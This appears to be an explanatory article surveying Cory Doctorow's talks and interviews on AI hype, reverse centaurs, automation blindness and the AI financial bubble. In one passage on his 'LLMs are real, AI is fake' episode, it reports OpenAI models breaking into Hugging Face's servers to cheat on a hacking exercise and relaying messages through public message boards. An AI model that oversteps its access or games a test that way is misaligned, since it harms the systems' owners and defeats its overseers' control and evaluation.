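# Cory Doctorow's podcasts, lectures and interviews on AI hype and the AI bubble

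## Who Cory Doctorow is and how he came to speak about AI

Cory Doctorow is a science fiction writer, journalist and technology activist, and a prominent critic of the artificial intelligence industry. Since September 2025 he has argued in lectures, podcasts and many press interviews that investors have put far more money into AI companies than those companies can earn back, and that employers will replace workers with AI whether or not it can do their jobs. He thinks stories about machines becoming conscious and taking over mostly help the industry raise more capital. He does see uses for the software, and his 2026 book takes its title from his distinction between good and bad ways of working with it.

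Doctorow comes from Toronto and lives in Los Angeles. He advises the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, and was once its European director. He also co-founded the Open Rights Group in Britain. His EFF biography lists young adult novels such as *Little Brother* (2008) and nonfiction on monopoly and the internet, and Novara Media's *Cory Doctorow on the Big AI Lie* puts his total at 36 books. He also writes a daily blog, Pluralistic. Many people know him for coining "enshittification", his word for the way online platforms get worse over time. On The Joe Reis Show's *Cory Doctorow on Enshitification, The AI Bubble, Reverse Centaurs* (2026), he explained that a platform is first good to its users, then locks them in, then takes value from them and gives it to advertisers and shareholders.

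### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

Doctorow describes AI at work with two terms from automation theory, which he defined in a September 2025 column, *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*. A centaur is a person who chooses to work with a machine's help, which he pictures as a human head on a strong and tireless body. A reverse centaur is a person whom somebody else has turned into a machine's assistant, working at the machine's pace. For example, a translator who runs a difficult paragraph through a language model, keeps two phrases and throws out the rest is a centaur. If her agency cuts her rate and sends her hundreds of pages of machine output to correct by Friday, she becomes a reverse centaur, even though the software may be the same. Doctorow applies the second term well beyond office work; his examples on The Joe Reis Show included Amazon's drivers.

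The paradox in the column's title is that some people who use AI describe a hellish ordeal while others say it has changed their lives for the better. Doctorow illustrates it with a summer reading guide that Hearst published in 2025, full of books that a chatbot had made up. His two terms draw attention to the job rather than the chatbot, including who decided that a chatbot would supply the titles and how much time anyone had to check them.

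In the book he turns this into a rule of thumb, which the privacy scholar Daniel Solove quotes at length in *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026). When people disagree about a tool, Doctorow bets that those who call it worse than useless had it imposed on them, and that those who swear by it decided for themselves where, when and how to use it. Choice surely matters to how people feel about a tool, but so does how well it does the task, and someone can adopt an assistant freely and still give it up in disgust. Choice also comes in degrees. An employee who "chooses" a coding assistant because her colleagues' use of it has doubled the expected output doesn't fit neatly into either group.

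The idea comes partly from his work as a science fiction writer. Before a visit to Australia in August 2026, he told the broadcaster ABC, in *Cory Doctorow thinks tech executives' story about AI is not an inevitability* (2026), that good science fiction is meant to examine whom gadgets do things for and whom they do things to, not to describe the gadgets. He conceded that science fiction writers are lousy at predicting the future.

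### Before AI: the argument about sales pitches

Before Doctorow had much to say about AI, he was warning critics not to believe the technology industry's own advertising. In 2020 Paris Marx interviewed him about Big Tech for the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, in an episode called *A Better Internet Requires Ending the Monopolies*. The show's summary doesn't mention AI. Some critics at the time blamed the harms of social media on something like mind control, believing that a company with enough data could steer what people think and buy. Doctorow replied that the cause was corporate consolidation. He wanted critics to stop believing the industry's exaggerated claims, companies to collect less data, and governments to enforce antitrust law.

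The reasoning is that an advertising company tells its customers it can change people's minds, so a critic who warns the public about that power is repeating the company's claim. Six years later, Doctorow was applying the same reasoning to AI. On This Is Hell's *How To Think About AI Before It's Too Late*, in July 2026, he described two ways of talking about layoffs. One grants that AI can do your job. The other holds that your boss is gullible enough to believe a salesman who says so, and will fire you anyway. He said people who start from the first "help them sell AI."

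This is shrewd advice on how to argue, but a limited guide to what is true, because a claim that suits the seller may also be correct. To judge whether AI can do a given job, Doctorow needs separate evidence about the AI and the job.

### The columns and the podcast

By 2023 AI had become hard for Doctorow to avoid. He mocked the industry's fear of its own products in a blog post that June, and in August he discussed AI, corporate greed and Taylor Swift on Gaslit Nation's *The Cory Doctorow Interview* (2023). In December he wrote *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* for Locus, a science fiction trade magazine. He complained that every business plan now had the word "AI" in it, even when the business itself had no AI in it. He had made a rule for his own events that the first person to mention AI owed everyone else a drink. He mainly argued that some technology bubbles leave something useful behind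 and others leave nothing, and that it can be hard to tell which kind you are in until it bursts.

Doctorow reads his columns aloud on his podcast, so what he has said about AI often differs little from what he has written about it.

In August he read *Why businesses lie about AI*, a commentary on an essay by Nikhil Suresh, who works at the consulting firm Hermit Tech. Suresh had talked with hundreds of executives and, more importantly for Doctorow, with their subordinates. According to Doctorow, Suresh found no proof at all that any business is benefiting from its use of AI. Suresh is well placed to notice when what executives announce differs from what their staff see, and the staff have less reason to overstate a project's success. But this is one consultant's account of conversations, so it is decent evidence that companies exaggerate but much weaker evidence that none of them gains anything.

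Doctorow posted the September episode, *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, on the 27th. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot.) He discussed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on a hacking exercise. The night before he published the column, a man at his event in Manchester started shouting that AI was "setting its own goals" and left before Doctorow could give his own explanation.

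A short Python program describes the hacking challenge to the chatbot and asks how to start. The chatbot suggests commands, drawing on years of published records from hacking contests. The program runs them, adds the results to its description of what has happened so far, and asks again. Doctorow calls the chatbot a kind of front end to a database of earlier contests. He argues that when the models passed messages through insecure public message boards, they were reusing a trick that American schoolchildren have long used against school firewalls. The models' dialogue was swaggering because they had learned from the transcripts of hackers, who like to show off.

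Engineers do build such systems roughly this way, and the explanation of the dialogue is persuasive, but the database comparison is less so. Records of past contests don't contain replies from a server that nobody attacked in them, so the model had to fit each command to the server's replies. Doctorow also expects a loop like this one to reach a dead end most of the time, which did not happen in the Hugging Face episode. He concedes more than his title suggests when he calls the arrangement "a *very* reckless way to operate a piece of autonomous malicious software." He and the man in Manchester might have agreed that the software was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether it wanted anything.

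### The Cornell lecture and the book

Doctorow gave his first speech about AI in September 2025. He doesn't enjoy discussing the subject, but people ask him about it all the time. "I made the tactical error of being sick of talking about AI," he told Ars Technica in *How to burst the AI bubble* (2026). He wrote a book about why he thought it was dumb to keep asking people about AI, and then had to talk about the book.

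Doctorow condensed the unpublished book into a speech for the annual Nordlander Memorial Lecture at Cornell University, where he holds a visiting title as A.D. White Professor-at-Large. In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, a column he read on his podcast on 6 October 2025, he called it his "first-ever speech about AI" and said he hadn't been sure how it would be received. It went well, and the financial part of the argument prompted a young man to ask how much of the stock market depended on AI. Doctorow lectured again at the University of Washington in December, and in January 2026 he discussed the bubble and the reverse centaur on The Joe Reis Show. Most interviewers encountered the argument after he had written it out in full and presented it to live audiences.

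The book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, came out on 23 June 2026. Quillette's *The Modern Mythology of AI* (2026) reviews a 240-page edition from Verso. Solove called the book provocative and essential. Another reader reviewed it in *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write. The post challenges Doctorow's cynicism about the AI safety movement but also proposes him as the kind of credible messenger the movement should recruit.

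Many of the interviews that followed were with outlets on the political left. The Nation's *A Practical Guide to Messing With Big Tech Oligarchs* (2026) billed him as the man to explain why AI is the biggest financial scam in history. Salon (2026) found pessimism about AI warranted and valued the book for imagining something better. The socialist magazine Jacobin interviewed him twice. *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026) marked the book's release, and *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), published in October, extended the discussion to machine consciousness and why stronger copyright would not protect anyone from ChatGPT. He met some resistance at Novara Media, which told its audience that it takes seriously the claims that AI will eliminate jobs or even kill everyone, and introduced Doctorow as a guest who thinks this is a mistake.

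He also talked to specialists. In *How to Think About AI (with Cory Doctorow)*, Dayen and Stoller (2026), who write on monopoly, hoped that AI might prove useful once the "huckster phase" was over. The legal scholars Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026) named their Lawfare Daily episode after the book and focused on investment and new ways of organising work. Soltys (2026), writing for Canadian startup founders, emphasised the centaur in the headline *Cory Doctorow on using AI without letting AI use you*. Software Engineering Daily's *Cory Doctorow on AI, Work, and Power* (2026) gave programmers an hour on labour and power. At Harvard, Larkin (2026), in *Digital life doesn't have to be this way*, described him as wanting people to be angry about tech monopoly and not blindly terrified of AI.

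| Date | Appearance | Host or outlet | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Nordlander Memorial Lecture | Cornell University | University |
| December 2025 | Lecture | University of Washington | University |
| 21 January 2026 | Podcast | The Joe Reis Show | Data and technology professionals |
| 22 June 2026 | Interview | Salon | General readers |
| 23 June 2026 | Interview | Ars Technica | Technology readers |
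| 23 June 2026 | Fighting Fascism podcast | The Nation | American progressives |
| June 2026 | Interview | Jacobin | Socialists |
| 30 June 2026 | Organized Money podcast | Dayen and Stoller | Opponents of monopoly |
| 30 June 2026 | Lawfare Daily podcast | Rozenshtein and colleagues | Law and national security |
| 14 July 2026 | Interview | This Is Hell | Left-wing listeners |
| 27 July 2026 | BetaKit podcast | Soltys | Canadian startups |
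| August 2026 | Interview | ABC | Australian general public |
| September 2026 | Downstream | Novara Media | British left |
| 29 September 2026 | Podcast with Joshua Goldberg | Software Engineering Daily | Software engineers |
| 1 October 2026 | Harvard Gazette article | Larkin | University |
| 29 October 2026 | Interview | Jacobin | Socialists |

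## The University of Washington lecture and the lines he reuses from it

On 4 December 2025, Doctorow spoke to a full house at the University of Washington in Seattle, in a lecture series on neuroscience, AI and society. He had 40 minutes to present the whole thesis of his unpublished book and warned the audience that he would talk fast. He posted the text on his blog the next day. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, Doctorow wanted to teach people who already disliked AI to aim their criticism at the parts that do the most harm.

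Doctorow began with his usual question about a gadget, which is who it does things for and who it does things to. He thinks technology companies would rather nobody asked. Mark Zuckerberg wants people to believe that friends can't talk online unless he listens in, and Tim Cook wants them to believe that a phone can't be reliable unless Apple approves the software and takes 30 cents of every dollar. Doctorow compares this to Margaret Thatcher's slogan "There is no alternative", which he calls "a demand dressed up as an observation." The speaker seems to be reporting a fact but is telling the listener to stop looking for other options. For example, "AI will replace call-centre staff" sounds like a forecast, but it's also a plan if the person saying it owns call centres. The forecast may still be correct if cheaper competitors leave the owner little choice.

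Doctorow's example of a reverse centaur was an Amazon delivery driver. AI cameras in the cabin follow the driver's eyes and take off points for looking the wrong way. They also watch the driver's mouth, because Amazon doesn't allow singing. Doctorow calls the driver a peripheral for the van, there only because the van can't steer itself or carry a parcel to the porch. His complaint in this example is that the cameras do roughly what the company bought them to do. For most of the lecture, though, he made a separate argument, that employers will buy AI that doesn't work, and one could accept either argument and reject the other.

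### The salesman and the radiologists

According to Doctorow, AI companies promise investors that an AI will do your job, and that your boss will fire you, keep half your salary and pay the other half to the AI company. Doctorow thinks the promise is false but will sell anyway. The University of Washington's announcement of the lecture, *The Reverse-Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), opens with his line that "AI can't do your job, but an AI salesman can convince your boss" to replace you with an AI that fails at it.

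He had a personal reason to choose radiology as his main example, because he was being treated for cancer at the time. He accepted that AI can sometimes find solid tumours that some radiologists miss, and said he would be delighted if his hospital used it to check their work. The radiologists there each read about 100 X-rays a day. The software would give an instant second opinion on each one, and if it flagged a possible missed tumour, the radiologist would look again. Each radiologist might then read only 98 a day, so the hospital would be paying for software that reduced its output but helped it find more tumours.

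Doctorow said nobody is investing hundreds of billions of dollars to make radiology more expensive. He imagined a salesman telling a hospital's chief executive to fire nine in ten radiologists and save $20 million a year, which the hospital and the AI company would split evenly. The remaining radiologists would approve the AI's diagnoses.

If the hospital still takes the same number of X-rays, each remaining radiologist has to do the work of ten people and check 1,000 scans a day. In an eight-hour day that leaves about 29 seconds per scan, down from nearly five minutes. Nobody can check a diagnosis properly at that speed, but the radiologist still has to sign off on it. When the AI misses a tumour, the hospital can blame the radiologist as the "human in the loop" who approved the result. This makes the radiologist what the writer Dan Davies calls an accountability sink, because the radiologist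 takes the blame instead of the executive who set the pace.

Doctorow later applied the term to war. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), he argued that AI's most dangerous military use so far has been to give commanders an excuse for bombing people they were willing to bomb anyway. He said a coin-operated fortune teller would serve the same purpose if people believed it knew things that humans couldn't. Here the targeting software is blamed in place of people, whereas the radiologist is blamed in place of a machine, but in both cases the people who made the decision escape blame.

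The radiology pitch is hypothetical, and Doctorow named no hospital that had accepted it. He changed the figures when he used it again on 25 June 2026 in *How to Think About AI*, an interview for the American left-wing news programme Democracy Now!. In this telling, ten radiologists cost the hospital $3 million a year. In the good version, it spends another $1 million on a chatbot that suggests a second look a couple of times a day. In the bad version, it fires nine of them, splits the $2.7 million saved between its shareholders and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and has the last one click OK "a hundred times a minute", though on Doctorow's own figures it would be about twice a minute. He added that radiologists are in short supply and that he wasn't saying they would end up like this.

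Presenter Nermeen Shaikh objected that leading cancer specialists see AI as a vital tool for helping doctors, and emphatically not for replacing them. "Totally," said Doctorow, and moved on to the industry's finances. Shaikh later said that the software reads images many times faster than a person and picks up subtle patterns, and asked whether it wouldn't be effective to have a radiologist review its findings. Doctorow replied that it would be fine if radiologists decided how to do the scanning, since they know more than he does about finding tumours. Some had told him that they do currently decide this.

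This is a reasonable answer about who should decide, but Shaikh had asked about results. If the faster arrangement found more cancers, patients might want it whatever radiologists thought. In his Seattle lecture, Doctorow had anticipated such a patient, someone who feels sorry for America's 32,000 radiologists but thinks the point of radiology is to fight cancer. He wants that patient to side with the radiologists, so he has to show that the cheaper service would be worse.

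### Why the checker misses things

He relies mainly on automation blindness, his term for people's inability to stay alert for errors that rarely occur. Airport security staff are very good at spotting water bottles because they find them all day, but they miss the guns and bombs that government testers smuggle through, because almost nobody else brings one. An AI that is usually right puts its human checker in the same position. If it misreads one X-ray in 200, someone approving 1,000 a day, at half a minute each, has to find five mistakes among 995 correct readings. In Lacy's interview *Cory Doctorow*, which the British left-wing magazine Red Pepper published in July 2026, he also said that people who only oversee an AI gradually lose the skill to catch its errors.

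The mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the service gets worse. As the software improves, the checker becomes less alert but also has fewer errors to miss. A patient needs to know whether the software and its checker together miss more tumours than radiologists working alone, and Doctorow gave no figures on this.

His programming example concerns libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for common tasks. A library for reading web pages might be called lib.html.text.parsing, and one for Word documents lib.docx.text.parsing. The library for PDF files should then be lib.pdf.text.parsing, but someone carelessly named it lib.text.pdf.parsing. A language model predicts likely words, so it writes lib.pdf.text.parsing, which doesn't exist. Attackers can predict this mistake and publish a malicious library under that name. The program then loads it automatically and sends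 them its users' data.

Doctorow calls such bugs "statistically indistinguishable" from working code, and a tired reviewer could easily miss this one. But a company can keep a list of approved libraries and block all others, which is tedious but doesn't depend on a reviewer staying alert. The example supports him best in companies that adopt the AI without such safeguards.

He said a senior programmer might recognise the trap, but employers most want to fire senior programmers. They are expensive, and they sometimes lead protests, like the one that cost Google a $10 billion Pentagon contract in 2018. He called programmers the "princes of labor" and said that firing them advertises AI, because if it can replace them it can presumably replace anyone. He also said that the programmers who love AI are almost all experienced people who choose how to use it. But practitioners at a retreat on the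 future of software engineering rated juniors as better with AI tools than seniors, according to findings published by the consulting firm Thoughtworks and quoted in Willison (2026). They worried most about mid-level engineers, who came up during a decade-long hiring boom and may lack the fundamentals.

### Art, copyright and bargaining

Doctorow said illustrators earn so little that replacing all of them wouldn't noticeably help to pay for the image generators. He thinks AI companies promote AI art to impress the public. To explain why he finds most of it empty, he told a story about a friend who teaches law. Professors used to write reference letters only for good students, because writing them was a nuisance. Now they give a chatbot three bullet points and get five paragraphs back. His friend, flooded with these letters, has another chatbot reduce them to bullet points again. The five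 paragraphs contain no more information about the student than the original three points did, and in the same way a generated picture expresses only what its maker put into the prompt. Doctorow's objection is to how little the person contributed, and he allows that people can contribute more by writing detailed prompts, choosing among many versions or retouching the result.

Doctorow opposes requiring a licence to train AI on artists' work, which many artists want. This is partly because he thinks each step of training is lawful and should stay so: copying web pages to analyse them, as search engines do; counting the words or pixels in them; and publishing the counts, which is how he describes a model. That description is generous, since models can sometimes reproduce long passages. He also doubts that a new right would pay artists. Copyright has kept expanding since 1976 while creative workers'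 share of the industry's income has fallen, because a handful of studios, labels and publishers can demand any new right as a condition of the contract. He would rather keep the US Copyright Office's rule that AI-generated work gets no copyright, so that a studio that wants to own a film has to pay people to make it. Above all he wants sectoral bargaining, in which all the workers in an industry negotiate with all its employers at once, as Hollywood's writers did in their 2023 strike. He says the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 outlawed this for most workers. That overstates the ban, since American unions can bargain with a group of employers that agrees to it, as dockworkers do, but can't force employers to join. His political point doesn't depend on this detail, because truck drivers have no use for a new copyright but might well support a campaign for stronger bargaining rights.

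### The lines that return

Charlie Warzel, who interviewed Doctorow for The Atlantic's podcast Galaxy Brain, called the question about gadgets Doctorow's refrain. It is one of several lines from the Seattle lecture that Doctorow repeated in 2026, often almost word for word.

| Line | Lecture, 4 December 2025 | Interviews in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a gadget serves | "who it does it for, and who it does it to" | Jacobin, June: "who the machine does it for and who the machine does it to"; ABC, August: "who the gadgets do things for" |
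| The salesman | "an AI salesman can convince your boss to fire you" | This Is Hell, 14 July: "your boss is such a credulous doof"; ABC, August: "an AI salesman can convince your boss to replace you" |
| No alternative | "a demand dressed up as an observation" | Lacy, 10 July: science fiction insists on "the contingency of technology"; ABC, August: "there's nothing inevitable about it" |
| The worker used up | "The van uses the driver up" | Democracy Now!, 25 June: "you're being used up by it" |
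| Accountability sink | "The radiologist's job isn't really to oversee the AI's work" | Salon, 22 June: "not as a targeting system, but as an accountability sink"; Democracy Now!, 25 June: "blame that guy" |
| Lunch money | "like giving your bullied kid more lunch money" | Democracy Now!, 25 June: "like giving your bullied kid extra lunch money" |

Several of these lines are reversals. Doctorow inverts the centaur, describes the van as driving the driver, and treats what sounds like a fact as an order. The hospital sales pitch and the reference letters are parables, short invented or retold scenes he uses to explain an incentive without economics.

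He also jokes a lot, often crudely. On Galaxy Brain he said bosses are "infinitely horny" for replacing workers with machines, and in Gizmodo's *AI Won't Replace Jobs, but Tech Bros Want You to Be Afraid* they are "insatiably horny". He does this on purpose. Larkin reports that at Harvard he said "enshittification" succeeded because it is rude, and that a little vulgarity, especially from someone angry, makes people more willing to listen to policy analysis.

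Doctorow usually casts the boss as the villain. In 2026 he explained the boss's motive with a joke that he told to both Salon and The Atlantic. A boss knows that the business keeps running when he stays home but shuts down when the workers do. He suspects that he is in the back seat with a toy steering wheel, and he sees AI as a way to connect it to the car. Having a single villain makes the argument easy to follow and repeat, but it also hides differences between the people involved. A hospital manager with too few radiologists may buy the same software as one who wants to fire them.

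He adds different material to these lines for different audiences. On Software Engineering Daily, he and the host, the programmer Josh Goldberg, discussed why companies impose less effective ways of working and what workers can do about it. His conversation with the lawyers Rozenshtein and colleagues moved further from the workplace, to "knowledge collapse", a human counterpart to the decline of AI models trained on other models' output. Rozenshtein now works for the AI company Anthropic.

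Doctorow said more about unions and class in left-wing outlets than elsewhere. Jacobin's June introduction called worrying about whether AI can do your job a blind alley. In October he told Jacobin that investors find the present kind of AI so attractive because its owners can improve it by buying more data and computing power. Experts have long had some power over people with money, who needed their knowledge, and Doctorow thinks investors love the idea of spending money to escape that dependence. Programmers of an older chess program first had to build a model of the board and the rules. A large language model has no such model and works from statistical patterns in enormous amounts of data, and he said that it will sometimes move a piece onto a square where it already has one.

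He used more familiar examples for the general public. On Soltys's podcast, he told Canadian listeners that he was "*Tron*-pilled", after the science fiction film, and said, "I fight for the user." He told ABC about a writer who uses a spell-checker to save time. Her editor notices, gets rid of the sub-editor and blames her for any remaining typos. This is the radiology example on a smaller scale, but he added an economic explanation that the Seattle version lacked. When a few companies dominate a market, they can lower quality without losing customers, so replacing people with worse software may be a sensible bet.

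### Can AI do your job?

"AI can't do your job" might mean that AI can't do all of an employee's work to the employer's standard, or that it can't do enough of the work for the employer to manage with fewer people. Doctorow's examples support the first claim much better than the second.

In the story Doctorow told ABC, a publisher dismisses a sub-editor even though a spell-checker can't do the whole job, because the publisher can live with a few more typos. He also conceded in Seattle that AI can make programmers more efficient at some tasks. If it saves each of ten programmers a tenth of the week, nine of them can do the work of ten, and an employer who doesn't want more software has a reason to dismiss one, even though the AI can't do any programmer's whole job.

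Faster work doesn't always lead to fewer workers, though. Justin Curl, a Harvard law student, suggested on a Lawfare podcast that if both sides in a legal dispute use AI to write far more, each has to do more work to reach the same settlement. In a field like that, AI could produce much more output without cutting jobs or getting clients a better result.

In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, Miessler loved the reverse centaur as an account of how AI will affect workers, but thought that people with Doctorow's position are wrong about what AI can do. He wrote that they give harmful advice when they tell their followers not to worry about learning AI, and compared it to telling people in the 1980s that computers were a passing fad. Doctorow expects mass firings, so he isn't telling people to relax. But Miessler has a point about skills, because someone who hears only "AI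 can't do your job" has little reason to find out which parts of the job AI can do.

Doctorow says AI can be very useful to people who choose it. He uses it every day to publish his blog, and in Seattle he described programmers who give it fiddly tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a web page look right in every browser. He told Salon that the morality of using AI depends on who it is used for and against. Speaking to Red Pepper, he praised the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which uses automation software to help the Innocence Project New Orleans clear people of crimes. He said that refusing every tool with a bad origin would leave activists with "a tin can and string" while their opponents had everything else.

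Choosing in this sense takes bargaining power. Radiologists have it as long as hospitals are short of them. Amazon's drivers have to meet a quota while cameras watch them, and Doctorow recommends a union for people in that position.

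## The bubble argument in lectures and finance interviews

Doctorow maintains that AI can't do most people's jobs, and he explains why investors keep investing in it by looking at the companies that do most of the spending. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have taken over their markets, which he thinks leaves them little room to grow. Their share prices depend on expected growth, so their bosses have to promise a new market, and AI lets them promise the biggest one, everybody's wages.

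### Why a dominant company needs a new story

A share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so investors pay more for it when they expect those earnings to rise. In his Seattle lecture, Doctorow illustrated this with the price-to-earnings ratio, a company's market value divided by its yearly profit. He gave Target, a mature retailer, a ratio of 10, and Amazon, a growth stock, a ratio of 36. At those ratios, $1 billion of yearly profit is worth $10 billion at Target and $36 billion at Amazon. If investors decided that Amazon had stopped growing and valued it like Target, it would lose about 72% of its market value even if its profit stayed the same. Doctorow put the fall at "75% or more".

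Doctorow slightly misdescribed the price-to-earnings ratio when he said that the market values Amazon at $36 for every dollar it "brings in". That phrase suggests revenue, but the ratio uses profit. Amazon's sales exceed $600 billion a year, and 36 times that would be over $21 trillion, many times what the company is worth. The argument works if one reads "brings in" as "earns".

Executives fear this fall because a high share price is useful to them. Amazon can pay for a key employee or a rival company with new shares, which it makes by "typing zeroes into a spreadsheet", while Target has to find cash. Each new share does shrink the existing owners' portion. When the price drops, employees who receive shares earn less and leave, and the company needs cash to replace them. Doctorow's example was Facebook, which lost $240 billion in value in one day in early 2022 after reporting slightly slower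 American growth than it had expected.

Doctorow concludes that big technology companies have to keep finding new things to promise, such as cryptocurrency, the metaverse and now AI. The hosts of The Nation's podcast called AI a scam, but Doctorow was more careful in Seattle. He said the bosses do hope to win these bets, but care more about keeping investors convinced until the next bubble comes along. He complained to Salon that left-wing critics who call endless growth "the ideology of a tumor" mistake this rational motive for a kind of madness.

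The weak step in the argument is the inference from dominance to stagnation. A company with 90% of a market can still grow if the market grows or if it charges more. Google has about that share of search, yet its search advertising grew 17% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a report linked in *Cory Doctorow puts AI revenue at $50bn against $1tn of spending* (Rijo, 2026). Facebook's parent, Meta, lost about three quarters of its peak value by late 2022, much as Doctorow's arithmetic suggests, but then recovered all of it by cutting staff and selling more advertising. The argument also doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which are young companies without a saturated market, though it helps explain why Microsoft, Amazon and Google would fund them.

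### The promise of wages

Doctorow says Morgan Stanley's $13 trillion growth story is based on the pitch that AI companies and employers can split a fired worker's salary. In his September 2025 column, he also cited the consulting firm Bain's calculation that the industry needs to bring in $2 trillion by 2030 to make its investments pay. If AI companies earned that much each year from half of the salaries saved, employers would have to cut $4 trillion of wages, close to a third of what American employers pay in wages and salaries. AI companies can also sell tools to happy "centaurs", workers who keep their jobs and are assisted by AI, but those sales might disappoint investors who want a return on this scale.

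Doctorow told Salon that investors who don't believe the pitch themselves can still invest if they believe a salesman can convince employers, as long as they sell their shares before the employers ask for refunds. He compared this to running from a bear, since they only have to be faster than the ordinary investors who buy from them.

### The student at Cornell

After the Cornell lecture, a student asked whether Doctorow meant that seven AI companies with no way to become profitable made up a third of the stock market, and that this bubble would burst and bring down the whole economy. Doctorow said yes. When the student asked what anyone could do, Doctorow said critics should puncture the bubble as soon as possible by attacking the claim that AI can do your job. The student had meant the crash, and Doctorow replied, "I think it's already locked in." He said a different government might fund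 a jobs guarantee, but he didn't expect that of Trump. Some of the audience laughed nervously as the student kept asking the same question in different tones of voice. In the column, Doctorow compared the student to an acting coach demonstrating the five stages of grieving.

Doctorow wants the crash to come sooner, even though it will do so much harm, because he says the bubble is still growing. He told Salon that it had doubled within a year, from $700 billion to $1.4 trillion, and that it would be even worse if it doubled again before bursting. He also thinks much of the suffering after a crash comes from governments cutting their spending just as everyone else does.

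Doctorow agreed with the student too readily. The seven companies that people usually mean are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, and all were profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money, but neither was publicly traded. A year later, Doctorow told Myriam François on her YouTube show, The Tea, that six of the seven were "losing ungodly amounts of money" to the seventh, Nvidia. Rijo pointed out that Doctorow didn't name the six, and that the technology groups that dominate American share indices report operating profits.

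Some of the companies are running down their cash, though. Alphabet spent $5.9 billion more than it took in during the second quarter of 2026 because it was building so many data centres. A company subtracts the price of a data centre from its profits gradually, over the years it expects the equipment to last. Hardware that cost $100 billion takes $20 billion a year off profits if it is expected to last five years, and $40 billion a year if it is expected to last two and a half. Doctorow told François that the industry assumes five years but the hardware really lasts two or three, and he called the gap "accounting fraud", though he named no company. If he is right about the hardware, reported profits are too high, which is a serious complaint but a different one from saying that the companies have no way to make a profit.

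In Seattle he said that the seven companies "endlessly pass around the same $100b IOU". He was probably thinking of Nvidia's plan, announced in September 2025, to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a big user of its chips. His column describes a smaller case, in which Microsoft gives OpenAI access to its servers and OpenAI records this as a $10 billion investment. OpenAI then uses the servers, and Microsoft records $10 billion of revenue. OpenAI does get real computing, but the $10 billion doesn't show that any outside customer wants to pay for AI. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would also lose both an investment and a customer.

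### A trillion dollars spent, fifty billion earned

By the summer of 2026 Doctorow had reduced the argument to a comparison of the AI industry's spending and revenue. In June he told Democracy Now! that the industry had spent $1.4 trillion on AI so far and claimed yearly revenue of $60 billion. He subtracted $10 billion that Microsoft gives OpenAI and OpenAI gives back, which left $50 billion. He used the $50 billion figure again in September, telling François it was "Easy to make $50 billion a year if you start with a trillion."

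Doctorow's spending figure of $1.4 trillion is plausible. Zitron, a public relations specialist, podcaster and one of the AI industry's harshest financial critics, wrote in *AI Is Too Expensive*, on Where's Your Ed At, that the largest cloud companies had invested over $800 billion in three years and planned to invest about $700 billion more in 2026. But Doctorow compares several years of spending with one year of revenue. By his own account, the industry spent about $700 billion in the latest year, which is 14 times what it earned, not 28 times. He confused the two periods himself on Democracy Now!, where he said $1.4 trillion "so far" and soon afterwards $1.4 trillion "a year".

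The revenue figure was out of date by the time Doctorow repeated it to François. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November. Doctorow distrusts annualized figures because, he says, a company can pick its best month and multiply by 12. But four quarters like the third would still bring OpenAI alone $40 billion.

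Other companies' revenue adds to this, but the total is hard to work out. Rijo cites an annual rate of $37 billion for Microsoft's AI business in April 2026, but OpenAI is a major Microsoft customer. He also reports that Anthropic's rate had passed $5 billion by August 2025. Axios (2026) reports in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through partners, so its figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's $50 billion. Even if the industry's true revenue were $100 billion, twice Doctorow's figure, it would be spending seven times that.

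### Does every question lose money?

The Australian podcast 7am introduced its July interview with Doctorow by telling listeners that AI companies lose money every time somebody asks a chatbot a question. Its blurb in InDaily SA's *Who decided Artificial Intelligence was inevitable?* (2026) reads, "The more we use, the more they lose." Doctorow bases his argument on unit economics. He told Democracy Now! that the early web lost money too, but each new user made it more profitable, whereas each new AI customer adds to the losses.

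A company's total loss can't show whether this is true. Suppose a company spends $10 billion training a model and earns two cents from each question. If a question costs one cent to answer, the company gains a cent each time and breaks even after a trillion questions. If it costs three cents, every question adds a cent to the loss, and the company would do better with fewer customers. Either way, it might report an enormous loss in its first year.

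OpenAI's total losses are enormous. DSHR's Blog (2026) gives a net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, but part of that came from changes in the value of financial instruments, not from answering questions. Rijo quotes Zitron's figure of $20.9 billion for the same year. The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. By Zitron's figure, OpenAI was losing money faster than in 2025, but its loss per dollar of revenue had fallen from about $1.60 to $1.09. The two figures may count costs differently, but nothing in them suggests that each new customer costs OpenAI more than the last.

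Doctorow's direct evidence is a set of leaked OpenAI accounts that Zitron reported. According to Rijo, Doctorow told François that they show a modest cost for inference (answering users' requests) and a marketing budget that OpenAI claims is larger than Coca-Cola's. A modest inference cost would normally weaken his argument, but, following Zitron, he thinks much of the marketing budget is really the cost of subsidised use. That may be true, since answering free users' questions is a way to attract paying ones, but the argument then depends on Zitron's interpretation of one line of the accounts.

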